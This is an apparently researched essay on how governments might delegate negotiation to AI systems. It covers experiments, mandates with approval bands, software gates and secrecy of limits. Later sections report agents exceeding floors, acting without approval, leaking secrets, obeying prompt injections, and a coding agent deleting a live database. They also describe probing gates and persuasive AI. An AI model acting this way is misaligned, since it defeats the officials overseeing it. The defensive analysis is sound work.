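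*Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay on AI in great-power relations, adapts the car industry's levels of self-driving to diplomacy. At level 1, AI helps diplomats on request, for instance by drafting letters or devising a strategy for trade talks. Level 2 automates particular tasks, such as negotiating prisoner exchanges. At level 3, the system runs peacetime diplomacy but chooses only from options written by humans. After repeated flights by foreign surveillance aircraft, for example, it might choose between doing nothing, expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions. Level 4 lets it choose any policy short of war, and level 5 also lets it declare war. When the essay came out in April 2023, the public knew only of level 1 systems. In negotiation, that still appeared to be true in early December 2026.

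These five levels mostly rank systems by how much of diplomacy they cover, which is a poor guide to how closely people should watch them. A prisoner exchange is only level 2, but a mistake in one could get someone killed. The older scale is more useful to an official writing rules for a delegation, because it specifies who must act before something happens.

### An experiment with 243 bargainers

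The most direct evidence on the three roles comes from a laboratory game. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, paid 243 people to trade coloured chips online in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours, so a trade could leave both sides better off. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players earned a bonus based on how much they had increased the value of their chips.

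Every group played three games in random order, one with the AI in each of its three roles. Players chose on each turn whether to use the AI, and could not see whether others were using it. The delegate showed its reasons, but a player who used it could not change or veto its move. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast 2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, powered all three roles.

Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its gain as a percentage of the largest gain the chips allowed. In an earlier study with the same rules, groups of humans without AI averaged 53.7%. The table compares the three roles with that baseline. Its last two columns give the two traders' average combined gain per accepted trade, in the game's payout units.

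| Role | Players who would choose it again | Change in group score | Offers made with AI | Gain per trade, AI-assisted offer | Gain per trade, manual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 55% | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 43% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 49% | 3.29 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Many players valued control. One who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Another, who wanted no help, wrote, "I don't trust AI bots."

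Only the delegate raised group scores by much, and even that result is uncertain. If delegates made no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested three roles, which made a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% cut-off. The gain is also somewhat larger than one would expect. It puts the delegate games at about 62%, whereas the same model reached 59.5% in simulations where it played all three seats, even though people used the delegate for only about half their offers. This discrepancy is within the margin of error, but some of the 8.4-point gain may be luck.

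Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. The delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged, but players could edit the adviser's offers and disregard the coach's feedback. People in this game tend towards small, even swaps, such as one chip for one, while the model usually proposed larger trades. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it (49% against 37%). The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed an offer after reading its feedback, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept to their first answer 96% of the time.

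The researchers' own figures support only part of this explanation. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser were worth almost as much as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29), even with the edits, and players bypassed the delegate slightly more often than the adviser. The two sets of games differed most in the offers people made by hand, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. Zhu and colleagues may be right that the delegate's bolder offers improved the trades available to everyone, but the adviser games had nearly as many good AI-assisted trades (158 against 160) and showed no such effect.

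The same doubt applies to the study's most striking figure. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI. If delegation caused this, delegates help the people their users negotiate with as well as the users themselves. But the difference isn't statistically significant after correction, and these players had chosen not to use the delegate. Zhu and colleagues accept that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to make that choice, which would explain at least part of the gain.

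### From coloured chips to cod

Within the chip game, there is a good argument for using the delegate. Each player knew the fixed value of their own chips, no trade went through unless another player accepted it, and a bad trade lost a player very little. People who were cautious mostly missed gains, and the scoring did not reward their caution.

A fishing quota has no single agreed value. A thousand tonnes of cod is worth one amount to the finance ministry and another to a coastal town before an election, and its value next year depends on how many fish survive this year. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that such problems run through foreign policy. The range of possible moves is unlimited, and negotiators can change the rules as well as the terms. Governments hide what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently.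 Governments also pursue several aims at once, such as security, economic advantage and political survival, so defining success is partly a political act. An AI system negotiating for a government has to work from some definition of success, and it will fill in whatever officials leave undefined.

A government also cares more about its own share than about the total. In the chip game, players who used the delegate earned slightly less on average than those in the same games who didn't (0.201 against 0.218 on the study's scale). Self-selection may explain the difference. But if a delegation's software produced an excellent deal for both countries and a slightly better one for the other side, the minister would want to know more before using it again.

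The relationship between the parties also matters. Strangers who trade chips for an hour have little reason to build trust, unlike neighbouring countries that meet every year to negotiate over fishing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that small, even swaps can signal good faith, which may have value that their score does not capture. They also kept the AI hidden, so players presumably thought its offers came from a cooperative person. They warn that the benefits to other players might disappear if everyone knew about the AI. A foreign ministry that discovered it had been bargaining with software might well become more guarded.

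Governments may also change their behaviour to defeat an AI system. Gerald McMahon, in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), suggests that leaders who fear being predicted by rivals' software may restrict the data available about themselves, add misleading information, or accept short-term losses in a trade deal to hide a longer-term plan. An AI delegate that had learned from a country's past behaviour would then perform worst against a government that knew the AI was being used.

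Government delegations may have more time than the players did, which would favour the adviser. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took an average of 10.55 seconds to answer, so those with an adviser or a coach had less time to read its answer. The delegate's users had nothing to review. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over a slightly better model because the better one took more than 40 seconds to answer. A delegation that has a day to consider an offer can use the better model and discuss its advice.

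### The case for keeping AI to preparation

Some people who study diplomacy have long supported the narrowest use of AI. *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicted that AI would automate routine tasks but that governments would probably keep it out of strategic decisions, for technical and ethical reasons. In December 2025, the Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* predicted that AI would remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term.

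The strongest argument for this position is that software has no access to much of a negotiation. Pérez-Hernández writes that an AI agent can report what every delegation said, but not what they meant or left unsaid. In *Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO* (2025), Zhuawu, a trade adviser at the Commonwealth Secretariat, makes the point about the World Trade Organization, where 166 members have to reach consensus. They reach much of it in informal conversations, and most of the negotiating documents are restricted, so a system could read every public paper and still misjudge where the talks stand. Zhuawu wants human intervention in all negotiating processes and suggests that governments consider limiting AI to particular stages.

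A ministry could give a secure system the restricted papers and its diplomats' notes of informal conversations. That would help, but diplomats don't write everything down, and some of what they know is a judgment about whether a particular counterpart is bluffing.

Zhuawu also worries about fairness, because many developing countries lack the computing equipment, data and specialists to use AI well. He expects countries with better systems to push for more AI in the talks to gain an advantage. Using AI to prepare could help poorer delegations without drawing them into that competition. He describes an exercise by Keld Jensen, a negotiation trainer, in which people bargaining without AI strayed off the subject and ran out of time. When one side used ChatGPT, they agreed just before the deadline, and when both sides did, they finished well ahead of it. People did the bargaining in all three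 cases. Zhuawu doesn't say how many people took part, so the exercise is weak evidence.

Some practitioners would limit AI even when it only advises. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don’t Tell Me What to Do*, worked with 32 humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and governments for access to people in need of aid. The negotiators found tools that set out the context, the options and the risks of each option more useful than tools that recommended a strategy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, they wanted level 2 or 3, not level 4. They tolerated occasional false statements because they already checked information with colleagues, although inexperienced negotiators were less able to catch the errors. As the chip game showed, preferring a tool does not prove that it performs better. But a chip game does not measure rapport with an armed commander, which in these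 negotiators' work affects whether aid gets through.

An AI system used only for preparation can still influence a negotiation. An official who reads the system's summary first may interpret the talks in light of it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects how officials treat a briefing as easily as how they treat an offer. Pérez-Hernández also fears that diplomats who depend on AI will lose some of their own ability to write and analyse under pressure, which they would need most if the system failed.

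### The case for letting AI open the talks

Andrew Moore, an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster NPR that AIs might eventually move beyond preparation and "start the negotiation themselves", after which human negotiators would settle the final pieces. The Institute for Integrated Transitions, a conflict-resolution organisation in Spain, republished the story as *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025).

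This division of labour makes some sense. Fisheries talks can involve quotas for several species, fishing seasons, net sizes and access to ports, and two AI systems could compare thousands of packages of these terms much faster than ministers could. People would take over before anyone initialled or signed a text, and the law requires people for those steps. Speed can also help to contain a conflict. Mark Freeman, IFIT's director, says in the same story that negotiators often have very little time to intervene before a conflict becomes entrenched, and he thinks AI could help them reach quick framework agreements even sooner.

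The plan's weakness is that a first offer is hard to take back and shapes the range for the rest of the bargaining. If the delegation's system opened at 9,000 tonnes when a diplomat would have opened at 6,000, the human who arrived to settle the final terms would have 1,000 tonnes left to concede before reaching the secret ceiling.

The choice of model can affect the opening too. Researchers at CSIS, the think tank behind the Ukraine peace simulator, asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about international crises. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while some others escalated in up to 45%. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one. Newer models have replaced those versions, so the percentages are out of date, but a ministry would still need to test its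 own model for such differences. Stefan Heumann, director of a Berlin digital policy think tank, objected in the same story that labels such as "escalate" are too simple, and that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations.

Zhu and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse of Moore's order. They would start with a coach, while people learn how far to trust the system, and offer a delegate later. That makes sense in a game where every turn carries similar risks. In treaty talks, however, the later moves are the most likely to bind the state. Moore's order is therefore legally safer, but only if both governments have agreed that the opening exchange is not binding.

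### The case for wider delegation with a veto window

Zhu and colleagues also propose a compromise between the adviser and the delegate. The system would queue each offer, with its reasons, for a review period and then send it unless the user cancelled it. They hope this would preserve the delegate's gains while giving users back a sense of control. They did not test this design, and players in their experiment could not veto the delegate.

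Companies already delegate some bargaining to software. Ma and colleagues cite Walmart, which used Pactum's software to negotiate with suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. These contracts suit delegation because there are many of them, their terms are narrow and the company can measure the results in money. A public purchasing office that buys thousands of routine items is in a similar position. So are two governments that adjust a cod quota each month within agreed limits, since an official could check a small change in a minute.

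Outside such cases, the window saves the ministry little time over approving each offer if the official feels obliged to examine them all, as Zhu and colleagues recognise. If the official examines only a few, the rest go out unread. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue similarly in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that, for high-consequence work, the expense of monitoring an AI system closely may make a human the cheaper choice.

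*Automatic Diplomatic* raises a more basic objection. Financial firms sometimes accept the risk of a sudden crash caused by software because they expect to profit over many trades. A government negotiating one ceasefire can't make up for a failure over many negotiations, so even a slightly higher error rate than a human's would be unacceptable. This argument is persuasive for ceasefires but much less so for monthly quota changes or orders of printer paper. Applying it also requires measuring how often AI systems and human negotiators make errors.

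### How little anyone has tested

Hardly anyone has published such measurements. Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related policy from 2018 to April 2026. They searched titles and abstracts for relevant terms, then examined 1,370 candidates more closely with help from language models. Only 12 papers evaluated AI on foreign policy tasks or close substitutes. Seven used games, such as the board game Diplomacy or simulations like Civilization. The other five covered military decision support, war games, escalation, bias about territorial disputes, and how models balance national interests against ethics. None compared an adviser with a delegate in drafting an agreement.

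The count depends on a strict definition. Another 413 papers dealt with related subjects, including general negotiation, which is probably the right category for the chip experiment. The search could have missed a relevant study with an uninformative abstract, although an audit of 500 excluded records found no missed studies. Governments may also run classified tests. Officials who can see those results are better placed to choose a role for the system than officials who must rely on the public record, which contains very little evidence.

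Pozniak and Sania don't want a league table of the best AI diplomats. They propose dividing the work into limited tasks that researchers can test separately, with an accountable human putting the results back together. Their examples follow the course of a policy:

- mapping the parties and their constraints
- detecting signs of escalation
- generating options
- reviewing draft language
- tracking whether the parties comply with an agreement

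For each task, researchers would write a card that specifies the scenario, the human's role and how to score the result. In a test of draft review, for example, they could check whether the system cites the right clause, tracks each obligation and flags ambiguous wording for human review. Where possible, they would compare the system alone, people alone and the two together.

A ministry would learn far more from this than from a general score. A legal office could plant twenty altered obligations in old fisheries agreements and count how many the system found and how many the office's lawyers found. Recombining the results is difficult because two clauses can each pass the test and still do damage together. The person who assembles the pieces therefore has to understand the whole agreement, which offsets some of the time saved. The list of examples also omits sending an offer, which is the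 riskiest form of delegation. The nearest task on the list is reviewing draft language, so even this programme would leave the sending of offers largely untested.

### Matching the role to the task

Tomašev and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, list task characteristics that should affect delegation. Four questions drawn largely from their list are enough for most decisions about agreements: whether someone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can measure the quality of the result, and how urgent the work is. They give the example that drafting an email is reversible but sending it to an outside party is not, which fits diplomacy well.

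A ministry should first consider whether it can undo an action. If it cannot, and a mistake would be serious, a named human should approve the action, however busy the office is. The ministry should next consider whether it can measure how well the system performs, because without that evidence it cannot justify giving the system more freedom. Speed is a good reason to delegate only when mistakes would be minor or easy to reverse.

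How much an AI system may do without approval can differ within one task, such as translation. According to the Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats*, human translators at the US State Department always review AI translations. That is clearly right for a treaty text, but a ministry could reasonably skip the review for a newspaper article that an official wants to read quickly, if the official knows that the translation was done by a machine and not checked.

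Any such decision tends to drift. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for office teams that work with AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to produce more will keep increasing what they delegate. It recommends a written register of each delegated task, with the permitted level of autonomy, the reason for it and the system's record so far. It also recommends that moving a task back to a human be routine and carry no stigma. For a delegation, the register could begin with these five entries:

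| Task | Can someone undo it? | Stakes | Can anyone measure quality? | Need for speed | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, until someone relies on it or signs it | Low for background reading, high for treaty text | Mostly, by checking against the original | High for large volumes | Delegate for background reading; adviser, with a translator's review, for anything official |
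| Clause comparison | Yes | Moderate, because a missed change can survive until signature | Yes, with planted changes | High late in the talks | Delegate for finding differences; a lawyer decides what they mean |
| Drafting | Yes, until the text leaves the delegation | Moderate to high | Partly: cross-references yes, political effect no | Moderate | Adviser or coach, with human approval before anyone outside sees the text |
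| Sending offers | Only in part, because the other side keeps the information | High | Poorly | Usually hours or days | Adviser, with human approval of each offer; a veto window only for small adjustments within limits both sides have agreed |
| Accepting terms | Often not | Highest | Poorly | Rarely too urgent for a human | Coach at most, and an authorised human accepts; automatic acceptance only within limits ministers have approved in advance |

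## Writing the system's instructions and limits

Once a government has decided which steps an AI system may take alone, officials must write that decision in a form a computer can apply. Mandates for human negotiators leave a lot unsaid. A minister can tell a negotiator to look after the coastal fleet because the negotiator already knows which ports matter and when to call home, but an AI system has only the information officials have given it.

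Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what can happen when AI agents have limited instructions. In December 2025, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, although one ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

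### A fishing quota in three bands

Suppose the two neighbours from the cod talks also share a herring stock and divide next year's catch by percentage. The home government would be content with 55% or more. It could live with slightly less, but would rather have no agreement than accept under 52%. Its officials might write the mandate like this (the example and all its figures are invented):

| Part of the mandate | Entry for the herring talks |
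|---|---|
| Goal | The largest share of next year's catch, agreed before the season opens |
| System may act alone | Offers that give the home fleet 55 to 60%, falling by at most one point a day |
| System must ask first | Offers from 52% up to, but not including, 55%, and offers above 60% |
| Red lines | No offer below 52%, and no change to fishing zones |
| Other triggers for asking | A new topic, a deadline set by the neighbour, a request for confidential information, or wording outside the approved clauses |
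| Expiry | Friday at 18:00, or as soon as the minister changes the mandate |
| Approvers | The head of delegation, or her deputy if she has not answered within two hours |

If the software rounds 54.6% up to 55%, an offer that needed approval will go out without it. The share is also only one term of the deal. A 57% share may be excellent for one year but very bad for ten years in exchange for access to coastal waters. The top band should therefore apply only to a standard package, such as a one-year agreement with no other concessions.

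Permission to offer 56% doesn't include permission to conclude a deal at 56%. The neighbour might accept within minutes, so the system should state in every offer that the minister still has to confirm any deal. If the head of delegation approves an offer of 54%, her approval should expire after a few hours, or as soon as the system changes a word of the text.

The goal needs as much care as the red line, because an agent that knows only its limit may settle too close to it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played both buyer and seller, and the buyers had one of five budgets. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price once it fell within budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Average discounts differed by nearly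 nine percentage points between budgets, partly because a buyer with little money can only complete a deal at a steep discount. Even so, an official who writes "anything above 52% is acceptable" may well get an agreement at 53%.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

The easiest way to impose a limit is to write it in the prompt, the text that gives a language model its instructions. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test for AI agents, has a "Hard Rules" section that instructs the buyer never to reveal its reservation price or accept a higher one. A model can still break such rules, because a prompt cannot enforce them.

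In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) describes relying on prompts to limit what a model does as "Pretty Please" enforcement. She cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She argues that prompts are useful for guiding a model but can't guarantee what it will do, because models make random errors and outsiders can manipulate them.

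Experiments give a rough idea of how often models exceed limits set in their prompts. In the haggling study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, the share of cases in which buyers went over budget ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for a small Qwen model. OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer overall, went over budget in 2.7% of cases. These are old models, and newer ones probably break such simple rules less often. But even a 2% chance of crossing a red line with each offer is too high for a delegation that sends 50 offers.

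*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested a mandate much like the herring one. In its benchmark, agents negotiate refunds, medical bills and similar consumer matters for a simulated client. Each agent may accept alone above a threshold, must ask the client within a band below it, and may not go below a floor. In 30% of situations, the client raises the floor partway through. Across 17 models, the agents went below the floor in 1 to 26% of negotiations. In 2 to 23%, they accepted a deal in the middle band or shared a protected document without the required approval. After the client raised the floor, 13% of agreements met only the old one.

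Liu found that 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A ministry that judged its system by the number of deals would have counted those agreements as successes. However, Liu used only models that anyone can download, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so the leading commercial systems would probably do better.

The alternative is to put a separate program, often called a gate, between the model and the outside world. In the herring talks, the model would not have the password to the delegation's email account. To make an offer, it would fill in a form with the share, the duration and any other terms. The gate would compare the form with the current mandate. It would send an offer of 57%, hold one of 54% until an approver agreed, refuse one of 51%, and record all three.

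A gate is stronger because it always produces the same result for the same figure, so officials can test it on every figure from 50% to 61% before the talks. The neighbour's arguments can't affect it either, because it only compares numbers. Baracaldo recommends storing the rules separately from the program that applies them. That way, if the minister raises the floor to 53% at noon, the gate applies the new figure to the next offer, even if the model's prompt still contains the old one.

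Gates also catch errors that nobody would otherwise notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined agents that handle tasks such as changing bookings. In 78% of the failures observed for one inexpensive agent, the agent broke a rule and the booking software accepted the change without an error message. Gates that checked each action against the rules and the current records prevented such failures. They added little where the booking or retail software already enforced the rules.

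A gate that checks only the form can miss a contradiction in the covering letter, such as a hint that 53% would be acceptable when the form states 56%. The simplest remedy is for the gate to generate the letter from the form, using approved sentences, and to hold any free text for human review. When Liu added a gate to one model, nearly all the unauthorised agreements disappeared, but the model disclosed secrets as often as before. Its overall success rate did not change significantly.

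Some limits are too vague for a gate. "Do not offend the neighbour" has no number in it, so a ministry has to rely on a model or a person to judge it. A gate will also enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. If an official types 25 instead of 52, the gate will allow an offer of 30%. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a security design for AI agents, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and tests that deliberately alter a rule to see whether the checks detect the change.

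Officials also need to check what happens after the gate holds or refuses an offer. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software with an approval point before each sensitive action. The software can also approve actions automatically, but a delegation should leave that setting off. If nobody responds to an approval request, the offer should remain on hold.

*Sapien* (2026) instead returns a blocked action to the agent, which can then correct itself without taking up a person's time. That suits routine office work. But in a negotiation, the agent could learn the secret floor by trying 53%, 52% and 51% in turn, and the head of delegation would never know. She should at least receive a count of blocked offers.

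The model doesn't need the floor, so officials can put 55 to 60% in its prompt and keep 52% in the gate. For any lower figure, the gate would return only a message that the matter has gone to the head of delegation. Without the floor, the model might plan its concessions less well, but it cannot reveal the floor either.

### When approval is worth its cost

Approval takes time, and a cautious reviewer will sometimes block a good offer. Review pays when

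p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

On the left, p is the chance that an offer is bad, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad offer, and L is the loss if a bad offer goes out. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly blocks a good offer, and G is the value lost when that happens.

Suppose each percentage point of the herring catch is worth €1 million. A bad offer in the approval band might concede five points too many, so L is €5 million. If p is 0.02, d is 0.7, c is €2,000, f is 0.1 and G is €300,000, review prevents an average loss of €70,000 per offer and costs €31,400, so the head of delegation should review offers in that band.

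Only €2,000 of that cost is the reviewer's time. The remaining €29,400 comes from good offers that she wrongly blocks, so a ministry would save more by letting her ask a question or correct a figure than by making her read faster. Review would still save money if she caught only a third of bad offers instead of the assumed 70%, but a ministry would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

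The same calculation explains the one-point daily limit in the top band. Without the limit, the system could drop from 60% to 55% in a single message and give away €5 million. If one offer can concede only one point, L falls to €1 million and review prevents an average loss of €14,000, which is less than the review costs. Small concessions can still add up to five points over five days, so the head of delegation should see the running total each evening.

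Reviewing every paragraph of routine wording can cost more than it saves. For example, if a mistake in a paragraph on exchanging catch statistics, which the system adapted from last year's agreement, would cost €20,000 to correct, review prevents an average loss of €280. But review costs €398 on average, of which €300 is for the review itself and €98 is for the times the reviewer blocks good wording, at €1,000 each. Checking a sample would make more sense. However, the "shall" that nearly derailed the Paris agreement also looked routine, so the exemption from full review should cover only wording that leaves every obligation unchanged. A program can confirm this most easily when the system copies an approved clause exactly.

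The formula is a poor guide to a single peace treaty because nobody can estimate L sensibly. It also treats p as fixed, although a clever opponent will look for the kinds of offers that the system handles badly. For both reasons, the 52% floor should stay in place regardless of the formula's result.

### The Oversight Game

The formula assumes that officials decide in advance when the system must ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that decides for itself when to ask. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only when the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

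An attentive human therefore can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati deliberately ruled out forced intervention, to model situations in which it is impossible or too expensive. They wanted to know when such an agent could still be left to choose.

The main result is that, under two assumptions, the human is no worse off whenever the agent benefits by playing instead of asking. The first assumption is that the human and the agent are playing a Markov potential game, in which a player's gain from changing their own behaviour raises a shared score, Φ, by exactly the same amount. The human's total value is then Φ + U, where the remainder U depends only on what the agent does. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that U does not fall when the agent stops asking, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

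The proof is that if the agent gains by playing, Φ rises by the same amount and U does not fall, so the human's total cannot fall. The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If their values differ by up to δ, the human is sure to benefit only when the agent gains more than 2δ.

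Both assumptions are hard for a ministry to meet. Officials often do benefit from being asked, because the questions tell them how the talks are going. A shared reward also requires someone to list the unsafe actions in advance, which is easy for accepting a share below 52% but very hard for using a phrase that will anger people in a fishing port.

Overman and Bayati first tested the idea on a simulated map, where an agent had learned its route before they added lava. The agent learned to ask when it was near the lava and stopped entering the lava. They then used 144 simulated office tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and kept 30 of them for testing. On average, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

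Those impressive figures come from an experiment in which the "human" was a second language model, trained alongside the agent. The researchers had labelled the risky steps beforehand, and the outcome was safe whenever the agent asked and its partner oversaw, which amounts to setting d at 1 in the review formula. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a tired official would perform at midnight. A delegation could still encourage the system to ask when something seems odd in the top band, where it may send offers alone. In the lower bands, the gate should require approval whether or not the system asks.

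### How the system bargains

Officials also have to decide how the system should behave towards the other side. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this question, a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for AI negotiators, then had every agent bargain with every other. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

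Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals than colder agents did. Dominant agents claimed more but created less value for the two sides together. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS, reports that the research has since passed 180,000 negotiations. Other agents routinely walked away from an agent that had been told only winning mattered.

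The right tone for a government's agent depends on how much harm would follow if the talks failed. If the herring season opens in a week and both fleets would overfish without a deal, a warm agent's higher chance of reaching one may justify giving up a point or two. It may not if the government can easily wait a year.

The overall winner owed much to preparation. Before the talks began, its prompt made the agent write out its reasoning about its priorities, the value of each item, its walk-away price, the other side's likely aims and several possible strategies. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93% of agents and left its counterparts among the most satisfied. The prompt also contained safeguards to keep this preparation hidden from them. A delegation can copy this approach, but notes that include its real walk-away price belong on a system that never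 sends messages to the neighbour.

In Anthropic's office market, instructions about tone made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got higher prices, but almost entirely because their asking prices were higher to begin with. These were colleagues trading small items, so the finding may not apply to negotiations between rivals. The choice of model mattered more. In two trial runs of the market, Anthropic gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

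The people with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found similar gaps in simulation. Weak seller agents facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average than a strong seller did, while weak buyer agents paid up to about 2% more.

PYMNTS reports that Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, already use AI negotiators for binding supplier contracts, so a purchasing ministry may soon face a supplier's agent that negotiates better than its own. Officials cannot rely on whether a deal feels fair, but they could run the same brief through several models against the same simulated supplier, compare the prices, and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

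### Keeping the reservation value secret

A foreign government will want to know how far the system can go. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and many models answer. In Liu's tests, agents stated their client's floor in 2 to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Of the 17 models, 16 revealed the floor more often than they went below it. An agent that stays within the 52% limit can therefore still ruin the talks by revealing it.

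Liu estimated how much revealing the floor hurts a negotiator by adding one sentence that disclosed it and leaving the negotiations otherwise unchanged. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the floor and 1 is the best achievable, results for two models fell by about 0.3. This is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the opponent to exploit any floor it learned. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain with and without knowledge of each other's reservation price, and Liu cites it as evidence that current models often fail to use such knowledge. A human diplomat who read the message would be more likely to use it.

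The best defence is to keep the floor out of the prompt. A filter can also hold any outgoing text that contains a figure below 55% or a word such as "minimum". The filter would miss a phrase like "slightly more than half", so a person still needs to read any free text.

The system's offers can also reveal its floor, even if nobody states it. Suppose the system drops from 60% on Monday to 58%, 56% and 54% over the next three days, and both sides know the talks end on Friday. The neighbour can work out that Friday's figure will be 52%. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 price negotiations in which the agent conceded along a fixed curve towards its limit. Prediction software that saw only the agent's behaviour estimated the limit to within 5% of the range in about 82 to 83% of cases. Always guessing the average would have come that close in about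 10%.

Rani's defence adds random variation to each offer, large at first and smaller towards the end, and blocks any offer that would pass the limit. This cut the accuracy of the predictions to between 33% and 40%. The drawbacks were modest: the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97% to about 90%, and reaching agreement took roughly 1.4 times as long. But the data were synthetic, the original agent was unusually predictable, and the prediction software had been trained on offers without the random variation. A government that negotiates with the same neighbour every year would have time to adapt to the variation.

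Response times can also reveal the approval band. If the system answers within seconds at 56% but takes three hours at 54%, the neighbour will guess that someone has to approve the lower figure. The delegation can avoid this by sending every offer at the same hour each day.

### Instructions hidden in the other side's documents

A negotiating system has to read what the other government sends. Some of that text may contain instructions meant for the software, such as a request to disclose a file, and the model may follow them as if its own officials had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agents in Liu's tests obeyed planted instructions in 5 to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. Such instructions raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points compared with negotiations against a cooperative opponent. False deadlines and invented legal limits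 made almost no difference.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same trick to make its opponents reveal their positions. It also ranked in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction, which kept it from winning overall. A neighbouring government that must negotiate again next year might hesitate to use the trick for that reason, but only if it expects to be caught.

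The most reliable defence is to limit the harm a deceived model can do. One model can read the neighbour's document and fill in a form with the proposed share, duration and conditions, but it has no access to the mandate and cannot send anything. The negotiating system then works from the form, and an official compares the form with the original document. *Sapien* adds a useful precaution by fixing an agent's permissions before it starts work, so that nothing it reads later can widen them.

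Using a second language model as the only guard is riskier. Baracaldo describes an attack that defeated prompt-based access rules in four agents and got past three protective systems that rely on language models. She recommends several different layers of protection and advises against letting a model guard itself. For a delegation, these layers could be the separate reader, the gate and a human who approves the final text.

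### Persuading the officials

If the software stays within its limits, the person who approves exceptions becomes the obvious target for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its answers, AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

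The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders made things up.

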